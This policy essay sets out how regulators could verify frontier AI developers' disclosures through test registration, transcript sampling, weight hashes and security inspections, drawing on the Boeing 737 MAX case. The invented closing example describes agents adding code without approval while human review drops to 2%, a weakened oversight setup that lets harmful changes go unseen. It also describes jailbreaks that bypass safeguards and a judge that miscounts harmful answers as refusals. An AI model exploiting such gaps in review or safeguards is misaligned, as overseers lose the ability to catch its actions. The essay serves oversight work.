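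A regulator can spot missing results by having the developer register its tests before running them. It can check the scoring by reviewing randomly chosen transcripts. If the developer has wrongly scored 5% of its transcripts, a random sample of 60 will include at least one mistake 95% of the time. The regulator can also rerun some of the tests itself.

The public should normally receive the scores and a description of the methods. Biological test results need more care because they may reveal which dangerous tasks a model does well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends wider sharing only where there is high confidence that sharing won't create hazards. This is a sensible rule for publication, but developers should not be able to use it to withhold results from cleared officials.

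A version without safeguards lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. It is also the most dangerous item on the list, so only cleared testers should use it, on the developer's own servers. They have to check that it is as capable as the public version, because the training that removes refusals can also damage a model's skills. They can do this by giving both versions the same difficult but harmless tasks and comparing the scores. If the version without safeguards does much worse, its failures on dangerous tasks are weak evidence that the public version lacks those skills.

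Officials who know what data a model was trained on can better decide what to test for and whether the model has memorised the answers to a benchmark. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers list all the biology-related data they used. The public needs only a summary, since the exact mixture is a trade secret and the data may include personal information. Officials can search the full data on the company's machines for questions from their tests. However, the search could reveal a secret test to the company, so officials should either control the search software or wait until they have retired the test.

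Officials can estimate the computing power used for training, *C*, in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved and the length of the run. Or they can use a common approximation, *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it was trained on. They can check the first estimate against cloud companies' bills and the second against the model file and data records. A large gap between the two estimates could mean the developer left something out.

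A developer should give the people testing its safeguards a list of known weaknesses before release, so they can start where its own staff stopped. Other developers whose products have the same weaknesses should also get the list. The public can usually learn about a weakness after the developer has repaired it, since publishing earlier would help attackers. Officials can compare the list with the developer's internal bug reports and with the rewards it has paid to outside researchers. If the developer paid a reward in March for a jailbreak that still works in June, the list should include that jailbreak.

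### Evidence about the company

Security records show whether somebody could steal the model's weights. A full description would help thieves, so developers should give it only to officials with security clearance and tell the public which security standard they meet and who checked. Paperwork is weak evidence of security, but inspectors can ask an engineer to show them, on the live system, every account that can copy the weights, much as British officials asked Huawei's engineers to query their database in Shanghai. Inspectors can also hire a team to try to break in.

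Internal use matters because several of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 ran on models that no customer could buy. A regulator should receive the figures ARI describes and an account of what agents can do inside the company without permission. The main harm from disclosure is that the details could show competitors how to speed up their own research. An inspector can check the figures against logs of computing power and code changes, and ask the employees who supposedly reviewed the work how long they spent on it.

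Records of real use show how a model behaves outside tests, but they should stay with the developer because they contain private conversations. To avoid relying on a sample the developer picked, officials can supply random numbers. The developer then retrieves the conversations with those numbers and removes names, and officials read them on site. To check whether the developer left conversations out of the numbered set, officials can compare the set's size with the developer's billing records.

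| Item | Public | Regulator | Cleared officials and testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results, methods and failed runs | Scores and a summary of methods | Everything except details that could help build weapons | Everything |
| Version without safeguards | Nothing | Confirmation that testers had it | Use on the developer's servers |
| Training data and computing power | Summary | Full records, read on site | Full records for dangerous subjects |
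| Known weaknesses | After repair | Number, severity and age | Full details before release |
| Security of the weights | Standard met and who checked | Results of inspections | Full details, read on site |
| Internal use | Combined figures for the industry | Quarterly figures | Logs, when something looks wrong |
| Changes after testing | Changes that affect published results | All significant changes | All significant changes |
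| Records of real use | Totals | Totals and random samples | Cases involving dangerous subjects |

### Changes after testing: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a developer has to report changes made after a review. Boeing gave it flight-control software called MCAS, which could move the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was steep and the g-force was high. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

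In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the g-force condition and let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, and the software could act again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about Boeing's original design, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents describing the later change to it. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

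Boeing's chief technical pilot noticed the new behaviour in a simulator in November 2016 and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The FAA officials responsible for training still did not hear about it, and the agency let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS responded to false sensor readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, though a jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

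Besides poor reporting, the causes included a bad design that relied on one sensor and Boeing's assumption that pilots would react faster than they did. The FAA might still have approved the aircraft if it had known everything. But its training officials were judging a weaker version of the system than the one on the aircraft, so they had little chance of spotting the danger.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by retraining a tested model slightly, connecting it to new tools or relaxing a filter. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack showed how much the instructions and software around a model matter, so a notice should cover them as well as the weights. In a May 2026 letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also come from the surrounding software and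 the computing power it can use.

The notice has to reach everyone who relied on the earlier description. Some FAA staff knew about the new version of MCAS while others approved training based on the old version. An AI developer might likewise tell a government's hacking experts about a new tool but not the biologists who had tested the model without it.

Officials can check for unreported changes to the weights with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one number in the file produces a different hash. The tester records the hash of the tested model, and an inspector later calculates the hash of the file used to serve customers. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed, but the change may not matter, so testers should rerun a short set of tests. Filters and instructions may change every week, so the developer can keep a complete log of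 those changes and send a notice only when one gives the model new abilities or weakens a safeguard.

### Objections to disclosure

Governments can leak or lose what developers give them. An office that held records of every company's security and unrepaired weaknesses would be a more attractive target than any single company. The best safeguard is to leave most of the material with the developer. Officials can read it in a secure room on the developer's premises, without phones, and take away only their conclusions and a hash of each document, which would reveal any later changes. Officials can't easily compare two companies' records this way, and they need the right to come back.

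Companies also worry about their trade secrets. American law already makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal them without authorisation, and ARI would protect the filings from freedom of information requests. It would also restrict examiners from taking jobs at the companies they examine, since they could take secrets with them. But companies should not be the only ones to decide what is secret. Anthropic, for example, chose what to redact from METR's report on its research. A regulator could instead let a company mark the passages it wants withheld, then decide whether each one contains a trade secret or would only embarrass the company.

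Small firms could not afford most of this, and few people propose requiring it of them. ARI's rules would apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would also exempt start-ups and very small companies. Such limits could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train, so ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on what models can do.

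Officials might also receive more than they can use. Reading 10,000 test transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks, but checking a random 60 would take five hours. A regulator should therefore require companies to keep complete records, but request only what it needs for a decision. The regulator still needs staff who understand the records. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

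The hardest objection to answer is that regulators can come to see things the way their informants do. The FAA relied on Boeing employees to do much of its certification work. ARI wants government examiners to supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. But close supervision can fail too. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

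ARI's safeguards are mainly meant to keep examiners and auditors from becoming financially dependent on the companies they check, or too familiar with them. Examiners would rotate between companies. If private auditors joined them later, developers would pay the fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In the final phase, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. These rules are much stricter than only telling companies to hire an auditor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire one.

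Politicians can capture a regulator as well. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that staff at the US testing centre, which the article calls CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs independence, technical competence, good security and the legal power to act. A body that answers informally to the White House does not fully meet the independence requirement, even if its staff are skilled.

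Congress could choose a different recipient for these disclosures. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that three newer bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, suggest using securities filings, which would inform the public directly. But investors care about what affects the share price, and the Medicare break-in, which alarmed a government, might have cost OpenAI too little to matter to them. Securities filings could therefore supplement reports to a regulator but not replace them.

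### A disclosure file for an invented model

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model called Tern. The rules combine the proposals above, and all the figures are invented.

| Time | What the developer provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | Training records, a list of planned tests, the hash of the weights | Regulator |
| 2 months before | A version without safeguards and a list of known weaknesses, for 20 business days | Cleared testers |
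| 1 month before | Test results, methods and failed runs | Regulator, with weapons details for cleared officials only |
| 10 days before | Notice of a change to the model | Everyone who received earlier results |
| Release | Summary of results, safeguards and the main judgement calls | Public |
| 3 months after | Figures on internal use, a random sample of real use | Regulator |
| 4 months after | Notice of a material change in internal use | Regulator |
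| 6 months after | Access to systems and staff for a security inspection | Cleared officials |

The training records show that Tern trained on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% of that speed, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The model has 10¹² parameters and trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, so the 6*ND* formula gives only 1.2 × 10²⁶. Nearly a quarter of the operations are unexplained. The developer says it used them in a later stage of training, in which the model practised tasks and learned from its scores. The formula leaves out the operations Tern used to produce its practice attempts. Officials check the logs for that stage and accept the explanation.

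A month before release, officials pick 60 of the developer's 10,000 safeguard transcripts and find that three were scored wrongly. The error rate across all 10,000 is probably between 1% and 14%. In all three cases, the automated judge had counted a harmful answer as a refusal because the answer opened with a warning. The developer corrects the judge and scores all 10,000 again.

Ten days before release, the developer retrains Tern briefly because it refuses too many harmless medical questions. The hash no longer matches, and the developer explains why in the notice. Cleared testers repeat 100 jailbreak attempts, and 14 work, up from two on the earlier version. The developer adds a filter, the testers try again, and the release is delayed by a week. Without the notice, the public summary would have reported the old jailbreak success rate of 2%.

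Three months after release, officials read 3,000 conversations at the developer's office, selected using random numbers the officials supply. They find no serious misuse, so by the rule of three the true rate is probably below 0.1%. But Tern has five million conversations a day, so up to 5,000 of them could still involve serious misuse. Officials therefore also ask how many accounts the developer has closed for misuse, and why.

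In the fourth month, the developer lets its AI agents add code to its research systems without approval. The share of computing power that goes to autonomous work rises from 15% to 40%, while the share of code changes that people review falls from 20% to 2%. The developer reports this within four business days. If an agent made ten harmful changes, the chance that reviewers picking at random would see at least one of them has fallen from 89% to 18%. The regulator asks the developer to raise the review rate for code that controls monitoring and security.

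At the six-month inspection, an engineer shows officials every account that can copy Tern's weights. The file lists 40 accounts, but the live system has 212, most of them left over from a project that ended before release. The developer deletes the leftover accounts the same day. ARI's blueprint would protect a company that finds and corrects its own filing errors in good faith, but officials found this one.
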